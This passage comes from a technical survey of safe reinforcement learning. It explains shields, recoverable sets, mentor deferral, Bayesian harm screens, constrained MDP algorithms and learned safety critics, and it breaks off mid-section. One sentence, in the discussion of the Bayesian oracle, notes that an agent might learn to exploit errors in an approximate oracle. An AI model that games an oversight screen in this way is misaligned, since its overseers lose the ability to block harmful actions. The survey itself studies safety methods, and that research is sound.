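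Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. They tested their algorithm, SafeMDP, on 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain with a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Within 525 measurements it explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area. A version that did not check for a way back soon got stuck. Another ignored the safety threshold and so treated every square as reachable. It drove over the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe move.

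The theorem doesn't cover this test, because the experiment used much narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires. With δ = 0.01, the theorem's intervals after 525 measurements would extend more than 600 standard deviations either side of the prediction, which is far too wide to be practical. The experiment used intervals of 1.4 standard deviations either side. The result shows that the three conditions work together, but it is little evidence of how often a rover would fail elsewhere, because Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the Gaussian process to the terrain.

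### Learning the dynamics behind a shield

SafeMDP assumes that the result of each action is known. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) drops that assumption and fits the Gaussian process to the dynamics themselves. But the method needs a backup policy and a region that this policy is guaranteed never to leave, such as the states in which a balancing robot is nearly upright.

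The shield is a form of model predictive shielding that uses a learned model. An action passes if, with probability at least 1 − εₜ, the system stays within its limits and the backup policy then brings it into the safe region within N steps. If the run starts in that region, the total risk of breaking those limits is at most the sum of the step risks εₜ. Keeping this sum to 1 per cent over 1,000 steps allows an average risk of only 0.001 per cent per step.

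Checking such a small risk by simulation with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 sample runs without a violation. A Gaussian process gives the uncertainty by formula instead, which makes the check fast enough to run before every action. In tests on continuous control tasks, Goodall and Belardinelli report no violations and higher rewards than other safe learning methods.

The proof holds only if the Gaussian process is well calibrated, meaning its stated uncertainty matches its actual errors, and the backup policy's region is correct from the start. Someone therefore has to know the dynamics near the robot's resting point, and only the dynamics farther away are unknown.

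*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) learns the backup policy as well, and extends the shield to rules about the order of events. For example, a hospital robot must not enter a ward between handling waste and disinfecting itself. The robot's position alone doesn't determine whether it may enter, so the method adds a small automaton that records which stage of the rule the robot has reached. The robot's state and the automaton's stage together form the state of a larger MDP, in which breaking the rule means entering a forbidden state. The backup policy learns to minimise the undiscounted probability of ever entering one.

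The step limits must again add up to at most ε, so they must shrink over time if the run never ends. If ε is 1 per cent and each limit is half the previous one, starting at 0.5 per cent, the tenth limit is about 0.001 per cent.

RECREG has three modes. In the first, the designer supplies exact transition probabilities, and the agent is safe from the first step. In the second, the agent estimates these probabilities from data, and the guarantee is statistical. In the third, the agent learns the risk of each action directly, without a model, and the estimates provably converge to the correct values. The impossibility argument implies that neither of the last two modes can protect an agent that begins with no data and no safe policy.

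Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, assume that the dynamics are those of a linear MDP, where every transition probability is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. The chance of remaining safe after an action is then also a weighted sum of those features, so the agent can estimate it by ordinary regression.

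The method is a probabilistic version of the backward procedure for the recoverable set. For a candidate set Ω, let p_N(x) be 1 inside Ω and 0 outside. Then, for every state x in Ω, work backwards through

p_j(x) = max over u of E[p_{j+1}(x′) | x, u].

Here p₀(x) is the highest achievable probability of staying in Ω for N steps. Hashimoto and colleagues replace each expectation with a pessimistic estimate, delete the states where the result is below 1 − ε, and repeat until there are no more states to delete.

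The remaining set may have been selected by chance, because the procedure searched for a set that its data support. The agent therefore collects fresh data that it uses only to test the finished set. If the set passes, then with a chosen level of confidence, the agent can start from any state in the set and stay inside it for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The guarantee covers only N steps at a time, so the risk of leaving the set can build up over a longer run.

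In their test, a car in a valley had to build momentum to climb out without exceeding limits on position and speed. The table shows the results of 30 training runs for each of two learning algorithms.

| | Runs without a violation | Runs that reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DQN, no shield | 9 | 23 |
| DQN, shield | 30 | 28 |
| SARSA, no shield | 9 | 23 |
| SARSA, shield | 30 | 20 |

The shield prevented every violation in 30 runs, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. The shield may also have kept some SARSA learners from building up enough speed. Hashimoto and colleagues tuned the width of the confidence intervals by hand and started with a shield that was already safe on a small region.

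### Asking a mentor

A mentor can know that an action is fatal, so the agent does not have to try it to find out. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) pairs a mentor with a pessimistic agent. The agent starts with a countable list of world-models, one of which must be true, and updates their probabilities as it gathers data. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them.

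Suppose β is 0.95 and four models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03. The agent considers the first three. One policy has values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in these models, and another has 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The first is better on average, but the agent chooses the second because its worst value is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the first.

Such an agent would explore very little on its own, so it sometimes lets the mentor act. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, weighted by their current probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. With a mentor value of 0.9 and a margin of 0.3, the agent above would defer, since 0.9 is greater than 0.5 + 0.3.

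Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that, for any class of events up to a given complexity, the designer can choose the models and β, without listing the events, so that the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event in that class.

The reason is closely related to the impossibility argument. For any event that has never happened, there is a model that agrees with the true world until the event occurs and predicts no reward afterwards. No data can refute this model until the event happens. If β is high enough, the agent takes the model into account and avoids the event. It avoids harmless new events for the same reason. The protection ends once the mentor has caused the event, even by mistake. The calculation is also intractable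 for any broad class of models, so Cohen and Hutter describe an ideal agent that nobody could run.

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, built a practical system for a milder problem, in which a person can repair the damage, for example by putting back an object that a robot arm has pushed off a table. Their agent learns to recognise and avoid states it can't leave by itself, and asks for help if it enters one. In simulated control tasks it needed fewer interventions than earlier methods. But it learns partly from getting stuck, so the method doesn't help when the first mistake is fatal.

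*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper by Plaut's group, deals with fatal mistakes and needs no Bayesian inference. It guarantees that the total chance of catastrophe goes to zero as the planned run gets longer, whereas older bounds would cover only the average chance per step. It doesn't consider reward, which the 2025 paper adds.

In both papers the agent relies on what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. If the mentor would take some action in state s′, taking it in a nearby state s is at most L‖s − s′‖ riskier than doing what the mentor would do in s. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it has to measure how far a state is from the states it has asked the mentor about.

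The algorithm uses an ordinary learner to predict the mentor's choices. When the learner proposes an action, the agent finds the nearest earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If the distance is at most a threshold ε, the agent follows the learner. Otherwise it asks the mentor and follows the answer. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the learner's predictions accurate.

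A wrong prediction in a familiar state adds at most Lε to the risk, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of wrong predictions. If the state has one dimension and the run lasts a million steps, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem sets ε at 0.001 and limits wrong predictions to about 32, which add at most 0.032L to the risk. The agent asks for help about 32,000 times (3 per cent of steps).

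With n dimensions and T steps, the number of questions the agent asks its mentor is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, that is 10 per cent of the steps in two dimensions and 53 per cent in ten. The share falls towards zero as T grows, but so slowly that an agent whose view of the world has many dimensions would depend on its mentor for a very long time.

Plaut and colleagues then prove that any algorithm with this kind of safety guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in an MDP with irreversible dynamics. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and acts alone, so any lasting damage the agent does early on counts against it. Earlier results of this kind covered only finite state spaces, where an agent can eventually ask about every state, but this one also covers infinite state spaces. As in Cohen and Hutter's work, the mentor need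 not be optimal, but here the guarantee goes no further than the mentor's own performance. It also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

### Bounding harm across hypotheses

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use a prior over hypotheses to build an action screen that works with any agent. Each hypothesis, or theory, gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The screen has to bound that probability under the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

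Suppose the data leave three theories, and the screen should reject any action with more than a 5 per cent chance of harm.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 |

The sum of the products gives an average chance of harm of 4.2 per cent, so a screen that used the average would admit the action. But if theory 3 is true, the real chance is 60 per cent.

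For independent observations from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues use the theory with the largest product. Here that is theory 3, so the screen rejects the action. They prove that, after enough data, the probability of harm under the chosen theory is at least the true probability of harm, because the true theory's probability approaches 1. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough. A learning agent also keeps changing its behavior, so its observations are rarely independent draws from one distribution.

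The second rule allows for this. It ranks the theories by their probabilities w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … and keeps theory n if

wₙ ≥ α(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

The screening rule rejects an action if the chance of harm under any theory it keeps is above the limit. With α = 0.04, it keeps theory 3, since 0.05 is more than 0.04, and rejects the action. With α = 0.1, it drops theory 3 and allows the action.

If the true theory has prior probability P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior probability stays above δP* forever. This is because the reciprocal of the posterior never rises on average, so it is unlikely ever to become very large. So if α is less than δP*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule keeps the true theory at every step, and the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps is never below the true chance. This guarantee holds from the first step, whatever the agent does,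 and requires no exploration.

It also makes the screen very cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a bandit with ten arms that explodes when a reward exceeds a threshold, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. The 1,024 possible reward rules were equally likely at the start, so for δ = 0.05 the theorem requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

The experiment ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each setting. With α close to 0, the screen rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the screen rejected few actions and the agent often died. For values in between, the screen performed about as well as one that used the average chance of harm. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions didn't hold here, was about as cautious as the second rule with a low α. Even a screen given the true theory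 allowed many deaths when its limit was 10 per cent per step, since 25 steps at that risk give a 93 per cent chance of death.

When the screen rejected all ten arms, the episode ended. Stopping is harmless in a bandit, but a moving car needs a backup policy.

The approach also assumes that a computer can find the probability of every theory and search for the most cautious ones before each action. In a post introducing the work, also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a co-author agrees that building such an oracle is probably the hard part. Bengio and colleagues add that an agent might learn to exploit errors in an approximate oracle. They suggest that a mentor could keep the screen from becoming too cautious.

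In an MDP, their example calculates the chance of harm from the next state:

P(harm | s, a, theory) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a, theory) × P(harm | s′).

If "harm" means a crash, the bound only checks one step ahead. When the car is at speed 4 with 10 cells left, every theory, including the true one, assigns zero probability of harm to accelerating, because the crash comes two steps later. The bound is therefore correct but doesn't prevent the crash.

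The theorem allows a wider definition of harm, because the chance of harm may be any function of the theory, the data, the state and the action. A designer could count entering a dead-end state as harm, or crashing within the next ten steps. Each theory then has to predict further ahead, so the check takes more computation.

Whether the screen rejects an action depends on how "harm" is defined. If "harm" means entering a state from which no policy leads to safety, the screen would let the robot at the mouth of the cave drop in, because a way home exists under both of its theories, one for each tunnel. Yet the robot has only a 50 per cent chance of choosing the right tunnel. If "harm" instead means that a particular backup policy fails, such as "take the left tunnel", the screen rejects the drop because one of the theories predicts certain harm.

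## How is an action screened when the limit is on total cost?

A crash is a single event, but fuel, wear and radiation doses add up over a run. In a constrained MDP (CMDP for short) with rewards r and costs c, the agent looks for the policy that

maximises E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] ≤ d,

where H is the number of steps in an episode and d is the limit.

### Why no single action is safe or unsafe

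The limit applies to a policy's total cost averaged over possible episodes, so it doesn't classify individual actions as safe or unsafe. Suppose each episode consists of one decision, and the limit on expected cost is 1. The agent can play safe, for a reward and cost of 0, or gamble, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 4. Always gambling exceeds the limit, but gambling with probability 1/4 has an expected cost of exactly 1 and an expected reward of 2.5, the highest the limit permits. Both policies use the same gamble, so the action alone isn't enough to determine whether a screen should admit it.

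*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) notes that the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to choose actions at random, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a best policy that doesn't. Ordinary planning methods also fail, because they choose the best action in a state by considering only what can happen afterwards. Under a limit on average total cost, whether the agent may take a risk can also depend on what it would have done in states it never reached. Heck and colleagues' shields faced the same obstacle in the example with two buttons.

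A limit on average cost also lets low-cost runs make up for high-cost ones. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum with a limit of 40 on total cost. Two standard methods, one of them Constrained Policy Optimization, met the limit on average by keeping costs low from some starting positions and concentrating on the task from others. A few runs had total costs about as high as those of an agent with no limit, even though the pendulum's motion involved no chance.

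### Putting a price on cost

The other standard method in that test was a Lagrangian method, which replaces the limit with a price λ per unit of cost. The agent maximises

E[total reward] − λ(E[total cost] − d).

The Lagrange multiplier on cost rises after an episode that costs more than the limit d and falls, though never below zero, after one that costs less. While the multiplier is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, so it can use any learning algorithm.

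In the one-decision example, the gamble is worth 10 − 4λ, so the agent gambles whenever the multiplier λ is below 2.5. If λ starts at zero, the agent gambles in every episode until λ reaches 2.5, and each of those episodes breaks the limit. After that, λ goes up and down around 2.5. A gamble exceeds the limit by 3 and a safe episode falls short of it by 1, so one gamble raises λ by as much as three safe episodes lower it. The agent therefore ends up gambling in one episode out of four, which keeps its average cost at the limit of 1 even though each gamble exceeds it.

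*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) describes Lagrangian policies as safe only asymptotically, with little protection during training. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists five earlier algorithms, some of them Lagrangian, whose regret and total violation both grow as √K over K episodes. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but the total keeps growing.

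### Keeping track of the allowance

If the limit has to hold in every run, the agent can keep track of how much it has left to spend. Let z be the unspent allowance, which starts at d and falls by the cost of each action. Let M(s) be the lowest total cost that some policy is certain not to exceed from state s onwards. The screen admits action a if

c(s, a) + M(s′) ≤ z for every state s′ that may follow.

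Suppose the agent has an allowance of 5 and proposes an action that costs 2, after which the lowest-cost continuation costs 4. The total is 6, so the screen rejects the action. A one-step check would admit it because 2 is less than 5, leaving the agent with an allowance of 3 and at least 4 in further costs. Another action costs 3, but the lowest-cost continuation after it costs 2. The total is 5, so the screen admits this action even though its immediate cost is higher.

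This screen uses the recoverable set of a larger MDP whose state is the pair (s, z), where z is the remaining allowance. A pair is in the set when M(s) ≤ z. After an admitted action, the remaining allowance is at least M(s′), so the first action of the lowest-cost continuation from s′ passes the next check. The screen is therefore recursively feasible if the limit d is at least M of the starting state.

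M has to cover the worst case. Suppose an action costs 2, the allowance is 6, and the lowest-cost continuation costs either 2 or 6 with equal probability. If M were the average continuation cost, 4, the action would be allowed, but half of all runs would then incur a total cost of 8.

Limiting the cost of every run can greatly reduce the reward. In the one-decision example, it rules out the gamble because a cost of 4 exceeds the limit of 1, so the best policy earns 0 instead of 2.5.

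### Learning with the allowance in view

A learner that doesn't know the dynamics can't calculate M. Sauté RL, the method that Sootla and colleagues propose, lets it learn the same information from penalties. The method adds the allowance to the state and updates it by

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ, with z₀ = d,

where γ is the discount factor for costs. Dividing by γ allows for the fact that later costs count for less. In the experiments γ was 1, so each cost was simply subtracted.

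Whenever z is negative, the learner receives a large penalty n in place of the ordinary task cost. Costs are never negative, so once the allowance z falls below zero, it stays there and the penalty continues. The learner's value function then serves the same purpose as M, because it assigns a poor value to any state in which the allowance is too small to cover future costs. Because the state includes the allowance, the ordinary planning equations hold again. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and the best policy still has a finite expected task cost, that policy is the best of all those that meet the limit with probability 1.

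The penalty must be finite in practice, and Sootla and colleagues used 200 for the double pendulum. Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that exceeded the limit. The number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000, which they attribute to numerical problems. On a simpler pendulum, they added the allowance to three learning algorithms, and every test run stayed within the limit. A few runs exceeded it in the more complex Safety Gym tasks.

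When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but hid the remaining allowance, z, from the double-pendulum agent, the agent left much of its allowance unused and did worse at the task. An agent trained with random allowances between 5 and 100 could work under different limits without retraining.

However, Sauté RL does not screen actions. The learner finds out which actions push the total cost over the limit by taking them, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent violations during training.

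### A test for each state under an average limit

Chow and colleagues keep the average limit but break it into a separate test for each state. Their method uses a Lyapunov function L, which gives every state an allowance for expected future cost. L is never negative, it is zero once the episode has ended, and its value at the starting state s₁ is at most d. A policy passes if, in every state s,

E[c(s, a) + L(s′)] ≤ L(s),

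where the expectation covers both the policy's choice of action and the next state.

Any policy that passes the test meets the limit. The test bounds the expected cost of step 1 by L(s₁) − E[L(s₂)], that of step 2 by E[L(s₂)] − E[L(s₃)], and so on. When these bounds are added, every term cancels except L(s₁), so the expected total cost is at most L(s₁), which is at most d.

To construct L, Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy that already meets the limit. They take the baseline's expected future cost in each state and add a share of the unused allowance for every remaining step. In the simplest version, all steps get the same share:

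ε = (d − baseline's expected total cost) / expected number of steps.

Suppose the limit d is 5, the baseline's expected cost is 3 and every episode lasts 10 steps, so ε is (5 − 3)/10 = 0.2. The test now requires that, in each state, following the new policy for one step and then the baseline has an expected cost at most 0.2 higher than following the baseline throughout. If the baseline's action leads to an expected cost of 2 from that state on and a bolder action leads to 4, the policy may choose the bolder action with probability up to 0.1, because 0.1 × (4 − 2) = 0.2. By the performance difference lemma, ten such steps add at most 2 to the baseline's cost of 3.

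The new policy then serves as the baseline for the next round. Chow and colleagues prove that every policy in this sequence stays within the limit and does at least as well at the task as the one before. Because d stays fixed, the permitted cost doesn't grow when the baseline changes.

The proof assumes that the costs and dynamics are known, and the sequence of policies may stop short of the best one unless the baseline is close to it. Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 25-by-25 grid in which the agent could cross an average of at most five obstacles per run. The method met the limit at every obstacle density and performed well, whereas the Lagrangian solutions began to break the limit as the obstacles became denser. For unknown dynamics, they estimated L with neural networks, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds. The learner also started from a random policy, which needn't be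 safe, but once it had found a safe policy, all later ones were safe. A follow-up, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), extends the method to continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies.

### Meeting the limit while learning the costs

Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a learner that doesn't know the rewards, costs or transition probabilities. The learner must be given one safe policy whose expected cost c₀ is known and below d. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, takes three steps before each episode.

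1. It calculates an optimistic reward and a pessimistic cost for every state and action. Both include an allowance for uncertainty, which shrinks with more data.
2. If the pessimistic cost of the safe policy is at least (d + c₀)/2, it plays the safe policy.
3. Otherwise, it considers all policies with a pessimistic cost of at most d and plays the one with the highest optimistic reward.

With high probability, no policy it plays has an expected cost above d. For S states and A actions, the regret over K episodes is of order

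H³√(S³AK)/(d − c₀),

so halving the safety margin d − c₀ doubles the regret. The margin matters because pessimism discourages the learner from trying unfamiliar actions. To counteract this, the algorithm adds a reward bonus for such actions, which has to be larger when the margin is smaller.

DOPE, by Bura and colleagues, adds a second kind of optimism by planning with the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data. This reduces the regret bound by a factor of √S. With little data, even the safe policy can appear to break the limit, so DOPE plays that policy for an opening phase of order S²AH⁴/(d − c₀)² episodes. Halving the margin d − c₀ makes this phase four times as long.

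Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on a simulated device that plays video from a buffer of up to 20 packets. The learner tried to keep the buffer from running empty, but could use the fast network service for an average of only 5 of the 10 steps in each episode. The safe policy used it for an average of one step. With 21 states and two actions, the formula gives an opening phase of about 550,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP broke the limit. DOPE's regret began to level off, while OptPess-LP's was still growing at a constant rate. OptCMDP, which has no pessimism about costs, learned fastest but broke the limit by a wide margin.

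The division by d − c₀ can be avoided in some problems. In StepMix, which limits lost reward, the leading regret term doesn't depend on the margin.

If the learner does not know a safe policy, it may be unable to avoid some violations. For this case, Liu and colleagues propose a Lagrangian method that aims for a slightly stricter limit than the real one and shrinks the margin over time. They prove that its total violation stays below a constant, however long the run. In this total, however, cautious episodes can cancel earlier violations.

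### Violations that later caution can't cancel

If C_k is the expected cost of the policy in episode k, the signed violation is the sum of C_k − d over all episodes. The strong violation counts only the excesses:

max(0, C₁ − d) + max(0, C₂ − d) + … + max(0, C_K − d).

In 1,000 episodes of the one-decision example, after the price has settled into its cycle, the 250 gambles exceed the limit by 3 each and the 750 safe episodes fall short of it by 1 each. The signed violation is therefore 0, while the strong violation, which counts only the excesses, is 750. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives power-grid overheating and automated anaesthesia as examples where caution afterwards doesn't undo the damage. Some recent proofs still bound only the signed violation, including the one in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning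 for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026).

The Lagrangian price cycles because it responds to past violations. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, instead calculate a new price in every round from the current estimates alone. They choose the lowest price at which the estimated cost is within the limit. If the cost jumps past the limit at that price, they mix the policies on either side of the jump. With accurate estimates, the agent in the example would gamble with a probability of about 1/4 in each episode, without a cycle. In tests of choosing controllers for a simulated quadrotor and a building, their method had a strong violation 6 to 9 times lower than two methods that respond to past violations. The setting is a contextual bandit, though, so the choice of controller doesn't affect the conditions in the next round.

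For MDPs, Zuo and colleagues propose a Lagrangian method called FlexDOME. It adds a bonus for random choices, so the probability of gambling falls smoothly as the Lagrange multiplier rises. Some multiplier slightly above 2.5 then gives a probability of exactly 1/4, and the multiplier can settle there. FlexDOME also penalises high multipliers and aims at a stricter limit, with a margin that shrinks as t^(−1/6) by episode t. Earlier proofs needed only the sum of the margins to cover the sum of the errors. This isn't enough to bound strong violation, because excess margin in one episode doesn't offset error in another. Zuo and colleagues therefore choose a margin that eventually covers the error in every episode.

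The strong violation then stays constant apart from logarithmic factors, but the margin greatly reduces reward and is still a tenth of its initial size after a million episodes. The constant may also be enormous, because the proof assumes the worst possible violation throughout an early period. Even with all other constants set to 1, that period lasts about 20 million episodes when H is 5. In simulations with H = 5, Zuo and colleagues used a margin 100,000 times smaller than the theorem's. FlexDOME's violations stayed near zero while those of two other Lagrangian methods kept growing, but the theorem doesn't cover the smaller margin.

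*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) proves that regret and strong violation can both be kept to order √K, even if an adversary changes the rewards and costs in every episode. The algorithm works even if no policy stays strictly below the limit, but the learner must see the complete reward and cost functions after each episode, including for actions it didn't take. Regret is measured against the best policy that meets the limit in every episode. If that policy had to meet the limit only in total, no algorithm could keep both regret and violation from growing in proportion to time.

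The table compares the orders of magnitude after a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Regret | Strong violation | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DOPE (Bura and colleagues) | 1,000 | 0 | A known safe policy |
| Yu and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,000 | Full rewards and costs after each episode, linear in known features |
| FlexDOME (Zuo and colleagues) | 100,000 | A constant | A known margin by which some policy, itself unknown, stays within the limit |

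All three measure a policy's expected cost, so low-cost runs can still offset runs that exceed the limit. To keep every run within the limit, the agent has to track how much of its allowance remains during the run.

### A limit at every step

Some problems limit the cost of each step instead of the total. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, study this case in environments with dead-end states. Their algorithm uses pessimistic cost estimates to compute a recoverable set, working backwards from the last step of the episode, and screens actions with that set.

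The algorithm needs one known safe way through an episode and a list of the states that can follow each action, but not their probabilities. The agent could end up in an unsafe state that the list omits, and it might never try the best action if the list wrongly includes an unsafe state for that action.

Uncertainty about late steps in an episode can also block a good action at the start. Shi and colleagues therefore give reward bonuses for routes on which earlier or later steps are still uncertain. With high probability, their algorithm never exceeds the limit, and its regret grows as √K.

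The problem is easier if every state has a known safe action, as Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) assume in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*. There are then no dead ends, and a pessimistic estimate of the proposed action's own cost is enough to keep the agent safe. Exploration is still difficult. In their example, a car at a junction can go slowly and let another car pass, or accelerate and merge ahead of it. Any speed in between leads to a collision, so the learner can't get from one safe option to the other by gradually speeding up.

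The algorithm by Roknilamouki and colleagues first tries actions very close to the known safe one. It assumes that costs are linear in known features, so these trials also provide information about distant actions. It explores more widely once its estimate of the safe set is stable. With high probability it never breaks the limit, but its regret grows as the gap between the limit and the safe action's cost shrinks, roughly in inverse proportion. Roknilamouki and colleagues also found and repaired an error in an earlier regret proof, which did not account for changes in the set of admissible actions as data come in.

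A learner that knows no safe actions can't rule out violations from the start. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* therefore adds up the amount by which each step's cost exceeds the limit and bounds that total, so a step below the limit can't offset one above it, even within the same episode.

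## How well do learned predictors of danger screen actions?

For a robot that steers by camera images, engineers can train a neural network, called a safety critic, to estimate how likely an action is to lead to failure later. They can't compute a recoverable set for such a robot because they have no table of states and can't write down how one image follows from another.

Let c(s) be 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise, and suppose that every run ends at the first failure. The critic's estimate Q should then satisfy

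Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s))γE[Q(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the action that the current policy takes in the next state s′. Each recorded step provides a training example, which moves the estimate on the left towards the value on the right. News of a crash therefore spreads backwards, one step at a time, to the actions that led to it. The screen rejects any action whose estimate is above a threshold.

With γ = 1, Q is the probability of ever failing. A smaller γ makes distant failures count for less. When the car from the earlier sections accelerates 10 cells from the wall, it crashes within three steps whatever it does next. With γ = 0.9, an exact critic gives this action a value of at least 0.9³ = 0.73, so a screen with a threshold of 0.3 rejects it. If the crash came 20 steps after the action instead, the value would be only 0.12, and the screen would allow the action.

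### Errors where data are scarce

A screen that works keeps the agent away from failures, so the critic's training data contain many ordinary states and few dangerous ones. A critic that is exact on 99 per cent of its data and wrong by 0.5 on the rest has an average error of only 0.005, but that 1 per cent may be the dangerous states.

If the critic overestimates an action's risk, the screen blocks the action and the agent never collects the data that would correct the estimate. An underestimate can be corrected because the agent takes the action, but the correction may require a crash. An agent that finds high reward in a dangerous region will keep returning to actions there whose risk the critic underestimates.

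*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem by collecting examples of failure in advance. The examples don't need to show the robot doing its task, so a supervisor can record a few controlled violations or reuse failures from other tasks. These data train the critic and a backup policy, which learns to choose actions with low estimated risk. Both continue to learn once the robot starts its task. In six simulated tasks, the method traded successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it was 3 times more efficient.

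Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deliberately train the critic to overestimate risk. Their training objective raises the risk estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the data, so unfamiliar actions get higher estimates. The agent draws up to 100 actions from its own policy. If none passes the screen, it executes the one with the lowest estimated risk, since it has no separate backup policy.

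The threshold depends on the recent failure rate. If the limit on the probability of failure is 0.1, the last batch of runs had a failure rate of 0.06 and γ is 0.99, the threshold is (1 − 0.99)(0.1 − 0.06) = 0.0004. In five simulated domains, the method had up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier methods. It can't prevent every failure, because an agent without prior data has to fail a few times before the critic has anything to learn from.

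Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability of failure after each policy update. One of its terms is √(2δ)γe/(1 − γ)², where δ limits how much an update may change the policy, and e is the largest change in risk that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this term is about 1,400e. A change of 0.001 in a single state therefore pushes the bound above 1, unless the critic's deliberate overestimation offsets it.

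### SAILR compares the action with the backup

In Recovery RL, the critic estimates the risk of continuing with the learner and the backup policy together. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that the critic's safe region can be smaller than necessary, which leads to needless interventions. In states that are already dangerous, a fixed threshold also rejects every action and hands control to the backup policy, even if the backup is no safer.

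Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compare the two risks instead. Their method, SAILR, has a backup policy μ and an estimate Q of the risk of taking an action and then following μ. It intervenes when

Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η,

where Q(s, μ) is the estimated risk of following the backup immediately. The table compares this rule with a fixed limit.

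| State | Risk under backup | Risk of proposal | Fixed limit of 0.1 | SAILR, η = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 0.01 | 0.08 | Admits | Rejects |
| Already dangerous | 0.60 | 0.55 | Rejects | Admits |

In the dangerous state, the fixed limit replaces the proposal with a riskier action.

If η is at least 0, the action with the lowest estimated risk always passes, so the screen never runs out of admissible actions. By the performance difference lemma, with failure in place of reward, the risk of a run is the backup's risk plus the gaps along the way. The screen caps each gap at η, and with discounting these caps add up to at most η/(1 − γ). Wagener and colleagues therefore prove that

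risk with the screen ≤ q₀ + (η + σ)/(1 − γ),

where q₀ is the backup's estimated risk at the start. The slack σ is the most by which any estimate Q(s, a) falls short of c(s) + γE[Q(s′, μ)], the value that the next state implies. It is zero if Q is exact or consistently pessimistic. The backup policy needs to be safe from the starting state, but not from everywhere.

With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the permitted risk. Estimation errors loosen the bound in the same way. If an otherwise exact critic is wrong by up to 0.005, σ can be as large as 1.99 × 0.005, which adds about 1 to the bound and makes it useless. The theorem uses the largest error in any state. The critic above has an average error of 0.005 and errors of 0.5 near the wall, so it is far too inaccurate for the theorem to give a useful bound.

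### Learning to do without the screen

SAILR also trains the learner to be safe on its own. Whenever the screen intervenes, the backup policy takes over the real system, but the learner's episode ends with a penalty of −1. The learner faces an ordinary MDP in which interventions are bad, so any standard algorithm can train it. Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for the finished policy when it runs without the screen:

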